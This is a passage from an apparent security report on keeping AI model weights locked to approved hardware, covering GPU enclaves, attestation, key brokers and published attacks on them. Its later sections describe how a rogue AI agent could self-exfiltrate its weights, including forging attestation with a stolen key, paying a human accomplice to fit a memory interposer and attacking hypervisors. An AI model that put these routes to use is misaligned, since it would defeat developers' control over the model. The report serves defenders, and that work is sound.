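Outside analysts have found further gaps. Jang reports that the H100 restricts access to its own memory but doesn't encrypt it. Some messages that coordinate the processor and the GPU stay readable, and the timing of memory transfers could leak information. The H100's generation also doesn't support confidential computing for large training runs, though its successor, Blackwell, begins to address this.

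Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026), in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, note that even on Blackwell, memory isolation and code verification depend on the CPU's enclave. A flaw in an Intel or AMD CPU could therefore expose weights on an NVIDIA GPU. They also describe composition attacks, which combine individually authorised operations into a sequence that leaks data. In RAND's example, a function that returns a single weight looks harmless, but an attacker can call it once for every weight in the model.

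Thiergart and colleagues see two promising solutions. The first is Ascend-CC, a 2024 research design that leaves the processor out of the trusted hardware and has the accelerator's firmware attest to the sequence of tasks. The second is to allow only large, combined GPU programs that reviewers have shown cannot leak data, alone or together. This second approach needs no help from the chip maker but makes the developer's software harder to write.

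Most of the slowdown should come from moving data. The H100 doesn't encrypt its own memory, so arithmetic inside the chip should slow little, but everything that crosses between the CPU and GPU must be encrypted and decrypted. That traffic can be small when a model is in use, because the weights cross once, when the model loads, and a 1,000-token request is only a few kilobytes of text. Keeping the slowdown small is harder when a model is spread over many GPUs, because they constantly exchange data.

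Blackwell encrypts the links between GPUs. In March 2026 Corvex (2026), a cloud company, announced that it was running a system of this kind in production on B200 GPUs, with attestation of both the processor and the GPUs, at "near native performance". That phrase is the seller's description, not a measurement, so a developer would want figures for its own models before moving them all into enclaves.

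### Which other accelerators have it

Jang compared the main types of accelerator from public documents at the start of 2026, and only NVIDIA's appeared to have confidential computing on the chip itself.

| Accelerator | Protection on or around the chip |
|---|---|
| NVIDIA H100 and Blackwell | Enclave and attestation on the GPU |
| AMD Instinct | No enclave on the GPU; an encrypted link connects it to the processor's enclave |
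| Google TPU (seventh generation) | Root of trust and secure start-up, but no memory encryption on the chip |
| Amazon Trainium and Inferentia | Isolation and attestation by the surrounding server, but no memory encryption on the chip |

The comparison is slightly unfair to Google and Amazon, because the H100 doesn't encrypt its memory either. But at an industry workshop in October 2025, a Google representative confirmed that TPUs did not yet support accelerator-level confidential computing, and said the company might plan to add it if demand grew.

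NVIDIA has since extended confidential computing to every component of its Rubin systems, according to VentureBeat. VentureBeat contrasts these systems with AMD's Helios racks, which put more emphasis on open standards for connecting chips.

These differences matter because developers use several types of chip. Anthropic trains and runs its models on Trainium, TPUs and NVIDIA GPUs, and OpenAI has made deals with AMD and Broadcom to supplement its NVIDIA hardware. Weights stolen from the least protected type of chip are as useful to a thief as weights stolen from any other. Developers could keep their most sensitive models on NVIDIA hardware, but then they couldn't use much of their other computing power for those models.

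### What the security proposals ask for

OpenAI's May 2024 post, *Reimagining Secure Infrastructure for Advanced AI*, put enclaves on accelerators first in its list of measures. According to Jang, it called for extending trusted computing "beyond the CPU host and into AI accelerators themselves". Google DeepMind's safety framework, published the same month, included TPUs with confidential computing in its highest security level, but TPUs still lacked the feature 17 months later.

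RAND's 2024 study is more specific. It defines five security levels, from SL1, which should stop amateurs, to SL5, which should stop most of the top-priority operations of the most capable states. Its experts disagreed about a great deal, but confidential computing was one of two measures on which they overwhelmingly agreed. RAND requires it from SL4 upwards, where available, on three conditions:

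- The enclave resists physical attack.
- A key that the enclave generates, and that never leaves it, encrypts the weights.
- The enclave runs only audited and signed code, which can output the model's answers but not the weights or the key.

In 2024, GPU enclaves did not meet the requirement to resist physical attacks. Thiergart and colleagues found in March 2026 that commercial makers still excluded these attacks from the threats they promised to stop. This gap matters mainly when the attackers are human.

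RAND didn't expect enclaves to be enough by themselves. SL4 calls for four independent layers of defence and SL5 for eight. One option at SL5 is to keep the weights permanently inside a device that can run and fine-tune the model but cannot output the weights. Nobody made such a device, and RAND judged that achieving SL5 was "currently not possible".

The industry was a long way from that level. Thiergart (2025), in *Security*, estimated that most leading developers were finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3, the level meant to protect against criminal syndicates and insiders. This was one person's impression, but Thiergart is well informed as co-lead of the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit that works with the developers' security staff. Thiergart also argued that no containment could hold a superintelligent system indefinitely, and that the aim should be to buy time by preventing immediate self-exfiltration.

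In August 2026 RAND was more optimistic, concluding that developers could build SL5 data centres with proven technology. This is compatible with its earlier judgement because it covers a narrower task. The proposed centres would only run finished models, with fixed software, few connections and restricted physical access. RAND recommends them for national security, emergency response and pilot projects, not for general use.

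The draft standard by Thiergart and colleagues also covers training and research, and aims to make SL5 achievable by 2028 or 2029. It cuts the whole network off from the outside world and confines the weights to "Weight Enclaves", which are isolated groups of machines with a physical limit on outgoing data, not enclaves on a chip. It lists self-exfiltrating models as a kind of insider threat, but leaves measures specific to them for later versions, on the grounds that defences against states mostly work against them too. That seems broadly right for keeping weights in. It is less obviously right for protecting keys, because a developer can search a visitor for devices but may have good reasons to give an AI agent wide access to its systems.

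Official standards have lagged behind the hardware. Jang notes that the US standards agency, NIST, last updated its guidance on confidential computing five months before the first confidential GPU shipped. In July 2026, NIST held a workshop on data-centre security, with talks on the SL5 draft, a RAND standard for SL3 and a government framework (NIST, 2026).

### The Weight Custody Manifest

In September 2026 OPAQUE released the Weight Custody Manifest, an open specification for the key-release step. It is meant for developers whose customers run a model on their own machines, where only a contract would otherwise protect the weights. The manifest is a file that identifies the weights and lists the conditions for unlocking them, such as the approved software measurements. The model's builder and a custodian, who runs the key broker, both sign it. The exchange is then essentially the one described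 above, with a single-use challenge and a key sealed to the machine that supplied the evidence.

The evidence that the exchange works comes from OPAQUE, which says it ran the exchange on an NVIDIA H100 and on separate AMD and Intel confidential servers in Microsoft's and Google's clouds (Pogorelec, 2026, *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware*). OPAQUE also says that two independent builds of its software produced identical output across 5,948 files.

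The public materials involve no special hardware. The demonstration runs the broker and the protected program together as one ordinary Python process, with made-up attestation evidence and a placeholder for the key. In a run Siddique describes in the Agentic AI Foundation article, the broker released the key when the evidence contained the approved measurement and withheld it when Siddique changed the measurement.

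A separate test suite makes 91 checks, all of which passed. The checks use invented root certificates and skip the cryptographic verification of GPU evidence. Passing them shows only that the software reaches the right decision about the evidence it receives. The claims that a real chip produces accurate evidence and that the weights stay hidden afterwards depend on OPAQUE's own hardware runs, which a developer would have to repeat on the machines it planned to use.

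Pogorelec also notes that, in every scheme of this kind, a valid signature can't show whether an attacker has extracted the key that made it. OPAQUE acknowledges this limit and does not claim to have solved it.

### After the software has loaded

The measurement describes the software as it was before it started. If the approved program has a bug in the code that reads incoming requests, an attacker could send a malformed request, take control of the program, and start copying the weights out. A new attestation report would still look exactly like the old one, because the chip is genuine and the program that loaded is the approved one.

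The enclave can make this worse because the isolation that prevents the machine's owner from reading the weights also prevents the owner's security tools from detecting an intruder inside the enclave.

Such bugs are a realistic worry because the trusted code can be very large. Pattern Labs and Anthropic list the Linux kernel, standard machine-learning libraries and every network client in the enclave among the places where a flaw could expose the weights. Software inside the enclave also processes everything the model writes, so a model that knew of a bug in that software might be able to trigger it with its output.

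One response is to trust less code. Pattern Labs and Anthropic advise starting from an empty software image and adding only what the model needs. NVIDIA's *Workload and Model Lifecycle* likewise leaves out unnecessary packages and disables interactive access for administrators. This takes work. RAND doubted that popular machine-learning platforms, with all their dependencies, would pass a strict review. Pattern Labs and Anthropic also recommend reproducible builds, in which several parties compile the same source code and compare the results. This would expose malicious code inserted during compilation, but not an unintentional mistake in the source.

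Another reply is to make authorisation expire. Under the Weight Custody Manifest, the protected software must renew its permission at set intervals or else stop serving the model and wipe its key. A developer could then withdraw a machine's authorisation after discovering a flaw. But this only works if the software follows these rules, and an intruder who controls it may not wipe the key. Siddique adds that a program can record a key as deleted while copies remain in memory.

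Expiry is also slow compared with theft. With hourly renewal and a connection of one gigabit per second, an intruder could remove 450 gigabytes, nearly a quarter of a two-terabyte model, before the first renewal. The renewal would still succeed because the measurements would not have changed.

Repeated attestation has the same weakness unless something in the report can change. Restarting the machine from a clean image before each report would remove an intruder that existed only in memory, but it would also interrupt the service. Attesting to the sequence of tasks, as Ascend-CC does, comes closer to showing what the software is doing now. An intruder would then have to steal the weights using only permitted sequences.

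RAND's limit on outgoing data is a useful backstop because it works even if attestation fails to detect an intruder. For SL4, RAND suggests using hardware, such as low-capacity cables, to keep a protected site's total yearly output below about 5% of the size of the weights. For a two-terabyte model, that is 100 gigabytes a year, so copying the whole model would take 20 years. RAND advises a wide margin, since a thief might need only a compressed copy or part of the model.

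The limit also restricts service to ordinary customers. A hundred gigabytes a year is about 25 kilobits per second, or roughly 800 tokens per second at four bytes each, shared among everyone the site serves. A developer could run more sites, each with its own allowance, but an intruder with access to 20 of them could copy the whole model within a year by taking a different twentieth from each.

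## Side channels and physical attacks on PUFs and enclaves

A side channel is an unintended leak of secrets through effects such as timing, power use or memory traffic. Physical attacks can also tamper with the hardware. Either can defeat chip binding, because an attacker who extracts a chip's key can impersonate the chip (premise 1), decrypt the weights (premise 3) and sign false attestation reports (premise 4).

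Some published attacks require the bare chip in a laboratory, others require a few minutes of physical access to the inside of a server, and others require only control of the server's software. These differences matter more for an AI system than for a hostile state, because an AI system cannot physically handle the hardware itself.

### Laboratory attacks on PUFs

No factory can deliberately make two chips with the same SRAM start-up pattern, but a laboratory can give one chip another's pattern after manufacture. In *Cloning Physically Unclonable Functions* (2013), Helfmeier, Boit and colleagues worked out the start-up pattern of one chip's memory, then edited a second chip with a focused ion beam, which cuts and deposits material at microscopic scale, until it produced the same pattern.

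This experiment shows that "unclonable" is not literally true, but it changes less for chip binding than it seems to. An attacker has to know the pattern before copying it, and can then imitate the chip in software without making a second one. Security therefore depends on how easily a laboratory can read the pattern. The experiment is weak evidence about that for AI hardware, because its target was a small microcontroller, whose memory cells are far larger and easier to reach than those of a modern accelerator.

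An attacker can also learn a chip's key by measuring its power use while it recovers the key. The fuzzy extractor that does this recovery draws slightly different amounts of power depending on the data it handles. In *Side-Channel Analysis of PUFs and Fuzzy Extractors* (2011), Merli, Schuster and colleagues used such a leak to extract a PUF-derived key from a configurable chip. The proof that helper data is safe to publish doesn't cover this attack, because it assumes that nobody can observe the calculation. Designers can mask the calculation with random values, as they do for ordinary ciphers, but this makes it slower and requires more circuitry.

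The basic proof also assumes that nobody changes the helper data. If an attacker can change it and then see whether the chip still recovers its key, each attempt may reveal something about the cells. This is probably the PUF weakness most relevant to an AI system, since helper data often sits in ordinary storage that software can write to. "Robust" fuzzy extractors detect such changes and stop. A chip maker could also put the helper data in fuses, which are harder to alter.

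Ageing makes a PUF less reliable but doesn't leak its key. At the pace Wang and colleagues measured, the average error rate would reach about 4.9% after ten years, which a key with 15 cells per bit could still tolerate. Heat would raise the error rate further, and hostile software might too, because the data a cell holds for long periods affects how it ages.

A failed PUF locks out the developer but does not release the weights. The danger is indirect, because the developer's backup of the model key may be much easier for an attacker to reach than the PUF.

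### Minutes inside a server

Most of the recent physical attacks on enclaves target the memory beside the processor rather than the processor itself. They use an interposer, a small circuit board between the processor and a memory module, which lets an attacker watch or disturb the traffic between them.

The processor encrypts this traffic, but less thoroughly than older enclaves on personal computers did. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues) attributes the change to Intel's effort to expand the memory available to enclaves from 512 megabytes to a terabyte. On current servers, the same data at the same address always encrypts to the same result, so an observer who can't decrypt the data may still learn to recognise it.

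Researchers disclosed three interposer attacks in September and October 2025. WireTap, from Georgia Tech and Purdue University, targeted Intel's SGX enclaves on servers with DDR4, an older type of memory. It extracted the key that signs attestation reports, using second-hand electronics that cost less than $1,000, according to SecurityWeek's *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security*. A practitioner's essay, *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, states that the attack takes under 45 minutes and that the researchers used a forged attestation report to join a blockchain's test network and receive its secret seed.

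Battering RAM, an even cheaper attack, uses an interposer that researchers at KU Leuven in Belgium and the University of Birmingham built for less than €50. They used it to reach protected memory on both Intel and AMD servers. It bypasses the software fixes that Intel and AMD released in response to BadRAM, an attack some of the same researchers published in 2024. KU Leuven says data-centre maintenance staff would have enough access to carry out the new attack, and that it would leave no trace.

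TEE.fail extended WireTap to DDR5 memory and therefore to the newest enclaves, Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP. Chuang and colleagues built their equipment for under $1,000, using tweezers, a simple soldering iron and outdated test instruments. Earlier work had put the cost of such equipment at about $170,000. They took an attestation key from an Intel machine with the status "UpToDate", meaning it had every security update and Intel's highest level of trust. They also extracted signing keys from a program running inside an enclave on AMD's latest processors.

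They then used the stolen Intel key to attack NVIDIA's confidential computing, which depends partly on the processor's enclave. Without extracting a key from a GPU, they forged the processor's report and presented it with a genuine GPU attestation from a different computer. This let them pass NVIDIA's attestation while running GPU workloads with no enclave protection.

The GPU's identity was genuine throughout, but nothing reliably tied it to the machine being verified. A broker could reduce this risk by encrypting the model key so that only the GPU's enclave could decrypt it, as in the strictest arrangement Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe. Someone who forged a processor report would then receive an encrypted key they couldn't use.

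TEE.fail requires the attacker to control both the server's operating system and its memory slots, according to *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*. The attack takes three minutes according to that post, or about 15 according to the practitioner's essay. Either would fit into a maintenance visit, but the equipment was bulky and slowed the memory, which an alert operator might notice.

A newer device removes much of that limitation. *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) describes a compact board that works at full DDR5 speed and takes minutes to install. The board drops selected memory writes, so the processor reads old data as if it were current. On Intel TDX, the team used this to switch a protected virtual machine into debug mode and to forge attestation reports. The attack also interfered with AMD's SEV-SNP. Like TEE.fail, it requires control of the server, according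 to The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026).

None of these devices reads the memory of a GPU such as the H100, because that memory sits inside the GPU's package, with no socket where someone could insert a board. This gives the weights some protection while the GPU is using them, but it doesn't protect a model key that the broker has already released in response to a forged report.

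### What one stolen attestation key is worth

An attestation key can be far more useful to an attacker than the data on the machine it came from. Chuang and colleagues could use the key they took to sign false reports on any computer, including one without an enclave. A rogue agent with such a key could present an ordinary rented server as a genuine, fully updated machine. If the broker accepted the report, it would release the model key, and the agent could decrypt its weights and run them anywhere.

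The damage a stolen key can do depends on the broker's policy. If the policy accepts any genuine Intel processor running approved software, an attacker could buy a second-hand server, take it apart in private and use its key. Guards at the developer's data centre wouldn't prevent this, because the attacker would never need to go there.

If the policy instead lists individual chips, only a key from one of those chips will work, and all of them are in buildings that the developer or its cloud provider controls. Chuang and colleagues recommend this approach, along with checking the machine's location. Chip binding has an advantage over ordinary confidential computing here because it reduces the number of useful targets from every processor on the market to a few thousand guarded ones, though it doesn't make any one chip harder to break.

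An attack does even more damage when many machines share a secret. TEE.fail also attacked the Secret blockchain, in which every validating computer's enclave holds the same master key. Attacking one machine was enough to obtain that key and expose the whole network's confidential data. A developer that wraps one model key for 10,000 chips takes the same risk.

### What revocation can repair

If the developer knows that somebody has stolen a chip's key, it can take the chip off the list, and the chip maker can revoke the certificate. Later reports signed with that key will fail verification. But the theft can be hard to detect, because a forged report looks exactly like a genuine one and an interposer may leave no trace. Revocation also can't recover a model key or weights the thief already has.

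The chip itself may be repairable. On Intel servers, a factory reset gives the processor a new platform identity. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* describes a planned Intel scheme in which a data centre's operator would sign a statement that a particular identity belongs to one of its machines. After a reset, statements about the old identity would no longer be valid, so forged reports under that identity would fail. When the essay appeared, Intel had not released the tools for this, and AMD had announced nothing similar.

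A reset also leaves the underlying flaw in place. Intel told the TEE.fail researchers that it could not change the memory encryption with an update, so anyone who regained access to the server could take the new key in the same way. Revocation therefore works best after a single theft, once the developer has noticed it and removed its cause, such as a dishonest technician.

### Whether the makers should defend against physical attack

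Intel and AMD both consider such attacks out of scope. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) states that the research "does not change" the company's position, and AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says that the company plans no mitigations for the same reason. Both companies had responded similarly to WireTap and Battering RAM, according to SecurityWeek's *New Attack Targets DDR5 Memory to Steal Keys*.

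The makers have a reasonable case, because they designed server enclaves for data centres, where the operator provides the physical security. The large cloud companies' sites have armed guards, biometric locks and constant surveillance. Memory encryption that also resisted interposers would probably be slower or protect less memory, and most customers wouldn't need it because the data centre's security already keeps strangers away from the servers.

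Chuang and colleagues reply that many customers use enclaves because they don't want to trust the operator. Some blockchain networks let anyone with a valid attestation report join from anywhere, so the person holding the machine may be the attacker. Those networks had also argued that physical attacks were too expensive and delicate to worry about outside a well-equipped laboratory. That argument is hard to defend when the equipment costs less than $1,000.

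Each side is right about a different use of chip binding. The makers' position is tolerable for a developer that runs its model only in its own guarded buildings, provided that the broker lists individual chips. It is a serious problem for a developer that sends encrypted weights to customers' machines, as the Weight Custody Manifest allows, because the customer has the server, plenty of time and possibly a good reason to want the weights.

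Researchers are also working on hardware that would withstand physical attacks by its owner. One four-year project mentioned in the practitioner's essay aims to build a signing chip that regenerates its key from a PUF, so that probing the chip would tend to destroy the key. The essay described extraction as physically impossible, but its author agreed to soften this after a commenter objected. The correction was sensible, because Helfmeier and colleagues copied an SRAM PUF. The chip would also need to protect the key during signing, which is when the TEE.fail attack extracted Intel's key.

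### Attacks through software alone

Enclave makers treat attacks by other software on the server as in scope and usually respond with updates. The attacks published in 2026 show that AMD's enclaves have not reliably withstood such attacks.

*Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (Shen and Qin, 2026) describes the most damaging attack for chip identity. It targets AMD's EPYC Milan, the first generation of processors with SEV-SNP. Each processor has a secret root seed, from which it derives the keys that sign its attestation reports. AMD made these keys depend on the chip's firmware version so that a machine with old, flawed firmware could not pass as an updated one. Shen and Qin ran their own code on the chip's security processor and extracted the root seed without touching the hardware. Anyone with the seed can forge reports for every firmware version, including versions AMD has not yet released.

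AMD replied that no action was necessary, because the attack depends on an older vulnerability. AMD's *MilanLaunchy Firmware Loader* says that the company mitigated that vulnerability in 2021 and that the attack is not possible on modern firmware. That is true of machines running modern firmware, but Shen and Qin assume an attacker who controls the host computer and can reinstall the old firmware. The attacker can then extract the seed and sign reports that falsely show the machine as fully updated, which the version-dependent keys were meant to prevent.

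A firmware update can't give a new identity to a chip whose root seed has leaked, so a developer would have to remove that chip from the authorised list. A cautious developer might leave the whole Milan generation off the list. Shen and Qin's result applies only to that generation, and they do not claim to have extracted the seed from later ones.

Replacing the stored seed with a PUF would probably not have prevented the attack. Shen and Qin found two ways to obtain the seed. One exploits the fuses in which AMD stores it, and a PUF would have removed that target. The other makes the chip accept unauthorised firmware as current, and the chip would then reveal a PUF-derived secret just as easily.

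Other attacks do not need the root seed. *Mior* (2026) describes how a malicious hypervisor can interfere with SEV-SNP's start-up so that important memory protections never take effect. The hypervisor can then read and change an enclave's memory or forge valid attestation reports. *SKYFALL* describes a side channel that lets privileged software recover data from protected virtual machines while the data is inside an AMD processor. The attack combines a new discovery about the processor's cache with gaps in AMD's fixes for an earlier attack. AMD assigned the flaw a public vulnerability number.

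Like TEE.fail, these attacks matter for models that run on NVIDIA GPUs. Side channels can even reveal a model directly. HyperTheft, a 2024 attack, extracted neural network weights from an enclave by observing changes in its encrypted memory. AMD's newer processors hide encrypted memory from the hypervisor to prevent this, although TEE.fail showed that an interposer can still expose it.

An attacker can also mislead a broker without breaking a chip. SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) reports that Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden and colleagues tested seven ways to tie attestation evidence to an encrypted connection. None stopped relay attacks, in which a client checks a genuine server but ends up encrypting its data for a malicious one. The affected products included Meta's system for private AI processing in WhatsApp.

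Sealing the model key to a temporary key in the signed report is meant to prevent this kind of substitution. Seven failures are a good reason to prove formally that a particular broker's version works, and to check which chip replied as well as which software it loaded.

### Attacks on GPUs

*GPUHammer* (Lin, Qu and Saileshwar, 2025) demonstrates a Rowhammer attack on an NVIDIA A6000, a workstation GPU. In a Rowhammer attack, a program reads some rows of memory so rapidly that bits in neighbouring rows change. The attack changed only eight bits, which was enough to reduce the accuracy of models stored in the GPU's memory by up to 80%, but not to steal them.

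*GPUBreach* (Lin, Yan and colleagues, 2026) showed that a program with no special privileges could gain access to all of the A6000's memory and steal the weights of a language model that another program was using. It could then take control of the whole computer. The attack worked with the card's error correction switched off, which the team found was the default at two cloud providers. Google paid a bug bounty of $600, and NVIDIA said it might update its security notice.

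NVIDIA's recommended defence was to turn on error correction. Lin, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *GPUThor*, caused 500 to 23,500 times as many bit changes as earlier attacks on GPUs, including some that error correction could not repair. They again took control of the host computer, but only if the hardware that limits a GPU's access to main memory was also disabled. NVIDIA planned to publish a new security notice in August 2026.

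These results provide little evidence about the security of GPU enclaves, because the affected cards don't have them. The team also tested GPUs with high-bandwidth memory, the type used in the H100 and its successors, and the attack failed on all of them. The results are better evidence about the cheaper hardware on which a small model might run, and about how quickly a recommended defence can fail.

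*PAGE404* (2026) examines hardware closer to what a frontier developer uses, NVIDIA's GH200, which combines a CPU and an H100-class GPU. Customers can divide the GPU into isolated partitions, but programs in different partitions could still affect each other's timing. A spy program could tell with 94% accuracy which of ten workloads its neighbour was running. Two cooperating programs could send each other up to 15,500 bits per second, with about 5% of the bits wrong.

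At that speed, copying a two-terabyte model would take about 33 years, but copying a 32-byte key would take less than 0.02 seconds. The channel can only carry a key out of a partition if the sender already has it. The simplest precaution is to keep other tenants' programs off any GPU that runs a sensitive model.

### What an attacker without hands could do

An AI system's position depends on which parts of an attack it can supply itself.

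| Kind of attack | Examples | What an AI system would still need |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory work on the chip | Cloning an SRAM PUF; measuring a fuzzy extractor's power use | A chip, a laboratory and skilled people |
| Brief access to a server | Battering RAM, TEE.fail, DDRop | Somebody to install the device |
| Control of the server's software | The Milan attack, *Mior*, *SKYFALL* | Control of the host computer and an affected processor |
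| Ordinary programs on a GPU | *GPUBreach*, *GPUThor* | Permission to run code on an affected card |

Laboratory attacks are the least worrying here, because somebody would have to remove an expensive accelerator from a guarded building and specialists would have to work on it for some time. A government could arrange this. If a rogue AI had human allies with that much skill and access, they would threaten the developer in more serious ways than by breaking its PUFs.

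Interposers are more troubling because an AI agent and a human accomplice could split the work. TEE.fail and DDRop both require control of the server's software, which a capable AI agent might gain by itself. The accomplice would only have to fit a small board, and might not know what it was for. This would still be risky in a guarded data centre, since the accomplice would have to bring in the device, reach the right server and avoid being noticed. Two-person rules for maintenance and regular inspection of memory slots would make the attack harder.

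An AI system would find help much more easily outside the data centre. If the broker accepts any genuine chip, an accomplice can work unobserved at home on a second-hand server, and a rogue agent that earns money could pay for the work. Accepting only individually listed chips closes off this route, so it may do more against an AI system than any improvement to the chips themselves.

An AI agent could carry out a software attack without a human accomplice, but it would not usually start with the necessary access. A model running inside a protected virtual machine does not control the hypervisor, which the attacks on AMD's enclaves require. Agents that a developer uses to manage servers or update firmware may be closer to having that access. An easy precaution would be to withhold those permissions from AI agents and to keep the permissions separate from access to the encrypted weights.

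AI systems have already helped find flaws in processors and boot software. In *AutoCAT* (2023), Luo, Xiong and colleagues trained a program by trial and error to look for timing leaks in processor caches. It discovered a new attack that evaded a known detection method and, on real processors, leaked data up to 71% faster than the best comparable attacks. In March 2025, Microsoft reported in *Analyzing open-source bootloaders* that its Security Copilot had helped its researchers find 20 previously unknown vulnerabilities in three bootloaders, the programs that load a computer's operating system.

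Human experts chose the targets and checked the results in both cases, and Microsoft's researchers had the source code. Neither project broke an enclave or a PUF. But both used AI systems much weaker than those of late 2026, so their results are better treated as a lower limit on what AI can find.

Secrecy is unlikely to make up the difference. AMD publishes little about how it protects its root seed, and the bulletin that first mentioned the Milan flaw gave no technical details. Two researchers, Shen and Qin, worked out those details by studying the firmware. AI agents, running in large numbers, can increasingly do this kind of slow, painstaking software work.

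Chip makers can use the same tools to look for flaws, and would gain the most from doing so before manufacture. Once a chip is in a server, its maker can replace much of the firmware but not the permanent start-up code or the memory encryption circuits. A flaw in those parts lasts as long as the chip does, so an AI system that later finds one would not need to find another.

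## Trust in the supply chain

The fifth premise of chip binding is that the chip's makers and its enrolment are trustworthy. An attacker who probes a server's memory starts with an honestly made chip, but this premise can fail at an earlier stage. Somebody might sabotage the chip before it reaches the data centre, or an honest company might lose the key it uses to vouch for its chips.

### One accelerator from design to resale

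Many companies handle an AI accelerator. NVIDIA, for example, designs its chips but pays the Taiwanese company TSMC to make them, and other firms build the servers. The table shows the stages of one chip's life.

| Stage | Who handles the chip or its keys | How they could defeat the lock |
|---|---|---|
| Design | The chip maker's engineers and suppliers of ready-made circuits | Add a circuit that reveals a key |
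| Fabrication | The factory | Alter the design after the engineers have checked it |
| Enrolment | Staff who test the finished chips | Copy the chip's secret, or register a key of their own |
| Certification | Whoever controls the maker's signing key | Certify a chip that does not exist |
| Firmware signing | The chip maker and the server maker | Sign firmware that leaks keys or gives false reports |
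| Shipping | Distributors and carriers | Swap or alter parts |
| Installation | Server technicians and the developer's administrators | Add an outside chip to the authorised list |
| Repair and resale | Repair firms, dealers and buyers | Use a chip that the developer forgot to remove from the list |

In 2014 the journalist Glenn Greenwald published an internal document in which the US National Security Agency (NSA) described intercepting network equipment on its way to customers, fitting it with implants and sending it on. An attacker could fit a memory interposer in the same way, so no accomplice would have to enter a guarded building.

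Resale is easier to overlook. An accelerator keeps its hardware identity when it is sold or returned to the maker for repair. If the developer doesn't remove it from the list, whoever receives it next has an authorised chip. Even after removal, the chip can still unwrap an old copy of the model key.

Much of the design, certification, firmware signing and authorisation takes place on networked computers, which an AI system acting alone could attack remotely. It could not physically alter a factory's equipment or open a crate.

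### What a PUF removes and what it leaves

The simplest way to give a chip a secret key is for the factory to generate one, write it into the chip and keep a copy. Anyone who steals the copy can impersonate the chip. In 2011 intruders broke into the security company RSA and stole information about its SecurID login tokens, each of which shared a secret with a server. Attackers later used that information against the arms manufacturer Lockheed Martin, and RSA offered to replace customers' tokens.

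Keys can also leak on their way out of the factory. In 2015 The Intercept published leaked documents describing how British and American spies collected SIM card keys in bulk as card makers sent them to phone companies. Gemalto, the largest card maker, agreed that an operation had probably taken place but denied that it could have led to a massive theft of keys.

A PUF can remove this risk. The chip derives a private key from its start-up pattern and gives the factory only the matching public key, so the factory has no secret to inject, store or send. The maker must permanently disable any test connection that could read the pattern. However, a chip without a PUF can get much the same benefit by generating a random key internally and burning it into its fuses.

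Somebody still has to certify that a particular public key belongs to a genuine chip. The computer that signs the certificate receives only a number from the factory's test equipment, so a dishonest employee could create a key pair on a laptop and submit the public half, without having to clone a PUF. The certificate would be valid, but the "chip" would be a program that could run anywhere.

An intruder who can add one public key to the factory's list can get one fake chip accepted as genuine. Stealing the maker's signing key is far worse, because the thief can then certify as many fake chips as they like.

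The developer can limit that damage by keeping its own list of individual chips and recording each public key in person when the hardware arrives. A forged certificate for an unlisted chip would then be useless. The developer would have to protect the list, but it is probably better placed to do that than to audit a factory on another continent.

### Altered and counterfeit chips

A hardware trojan is a malicious change to a chip's circuitry. The best-documented examples are research prototypes. *Stealthy Dopant-Level Hardware Trojans* (Becker, Regazzoni and colleagues, 2013) showed how a factory could sabotage a random number generator based on Intel's design by changing only the chemical treatment of a few existing transistors. This could reduce the unpredictability of a 128-bit number to, for example, 32 bits, and the generator would still pass its self-test and the standard tests of randomness.

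Such a trojan could defeat chip binding without tampering with the chip's identity. The key broker encrypts the model key with a temporary public key that the enclave generates from random numbers. If those numbers have only 32 bits of unpredictability, an attacker who records the exchange can recover the model key by trying about 4 billion possibilities, which one computer can do easily.

In *A2: Analog Malicious Hardware* (2016), Yang, Hicks and colleagues built a trojan into a real processor. A tiny component stores a little charge each time a particular wire switches. If a program makes the wire switch often enough in a short time, the charge builds up and triggers the trojan, which gives that program full control of the processor. Someone at the factory would have to plant the trojan, but software alone could trigger it afterwards, so an AI agent that learned of it could use it without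 further human help.

Counterfeits are a more ordinary problem. In 2012, a US Senate committee reported finding about 1,800 cases of suspected counterfeit parts in the military supply chain, involving more than a million components. Many counterfeits are old chips, cleaned and relabelled. *AI's hidden attack surface* (Osborne, 2026) lists counterfeit chips in global distribution among the current risks to AI hardware.

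Attestation is quite good at catching counterfeit accelerators, because a fake has no certified key. It helps less with the memory modules and other parts around the accelerator, which often have no identity to check. It also cannot detect whether a previous owner extracted the key from a genuine accelerator before selling it.

### Leaked signing keys

A processor or server typically accepts start-up firmware only if the right company has signed it. Anyone who steals the signing key can produce firmware that the hardware accepts as genuine, and firmware that runs early enough can misreport everything loaded after it.

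*Repeatable Supply Chain Security Failures in Firmware Key Management* (Matrosov and Pagani, 2025) collects cases from PCs and servers. Several involve Boot Guard, Intel's system for checking the first firmware a computer runs at startup.

- **October 2022:** a user of the code-sharing site GitHub published 6 gigabytes of firmware material that included five private Boot Guard keys. Together with a sixth key, they affected 47 products from Lenovo, Supermicro and Intel.
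- **April 2023:** a ransomware gang stole data from the computer maker MSI and released it. The leak included four Boot Guard keys that affected 116 devices, and 27 firmware-signing keys that affected 57 products.
- **Early 2025:** two private keys turned up inside a firmware update for computers made by Clevo. Matrosov and Pagani found 15 firmware images for another company's devices that relied on the same keys.

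These leaks are hard to repair because the computer stores a hash of the Boot Guard key information in fuses, which nobody can easily change. Some firmware released in 2025 still depended on keys that had leaked years earlier.

Some manufacturers have also shipped finished products with test keys. AMI, a large supplier of firmware tools, had given them the keys as samples labelled "DO NOT TRUST". *Compromising the Secure Boot Process* (Schneier, 2024) reports that the private half of one key leaked, protected by a passcode that could be cracked, and that hardly anyone noticed until January 2023. Matrosov and Pagani found the problem, which they named PKfail, in around 10% of the firmware they examined. PKfail was easier to fix because the key was not in fuses. CERT/CC, which coordinates responses to security flaws, pointed owners to firmware updates and a tool for replacing the key. By May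 2025 the researchers had found no affected devices among that year's releases.

None of these keys belonged to an AI accelerator, and a company that makes a few expensive chips may protect its keys better than the PC industry does. The cases are still relevant because they include well-known server suppliers, and because the thieves got MSI's keys by breaking into a company's network, which a capable AI agent could also attempt.

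### The AMD microcode flaw

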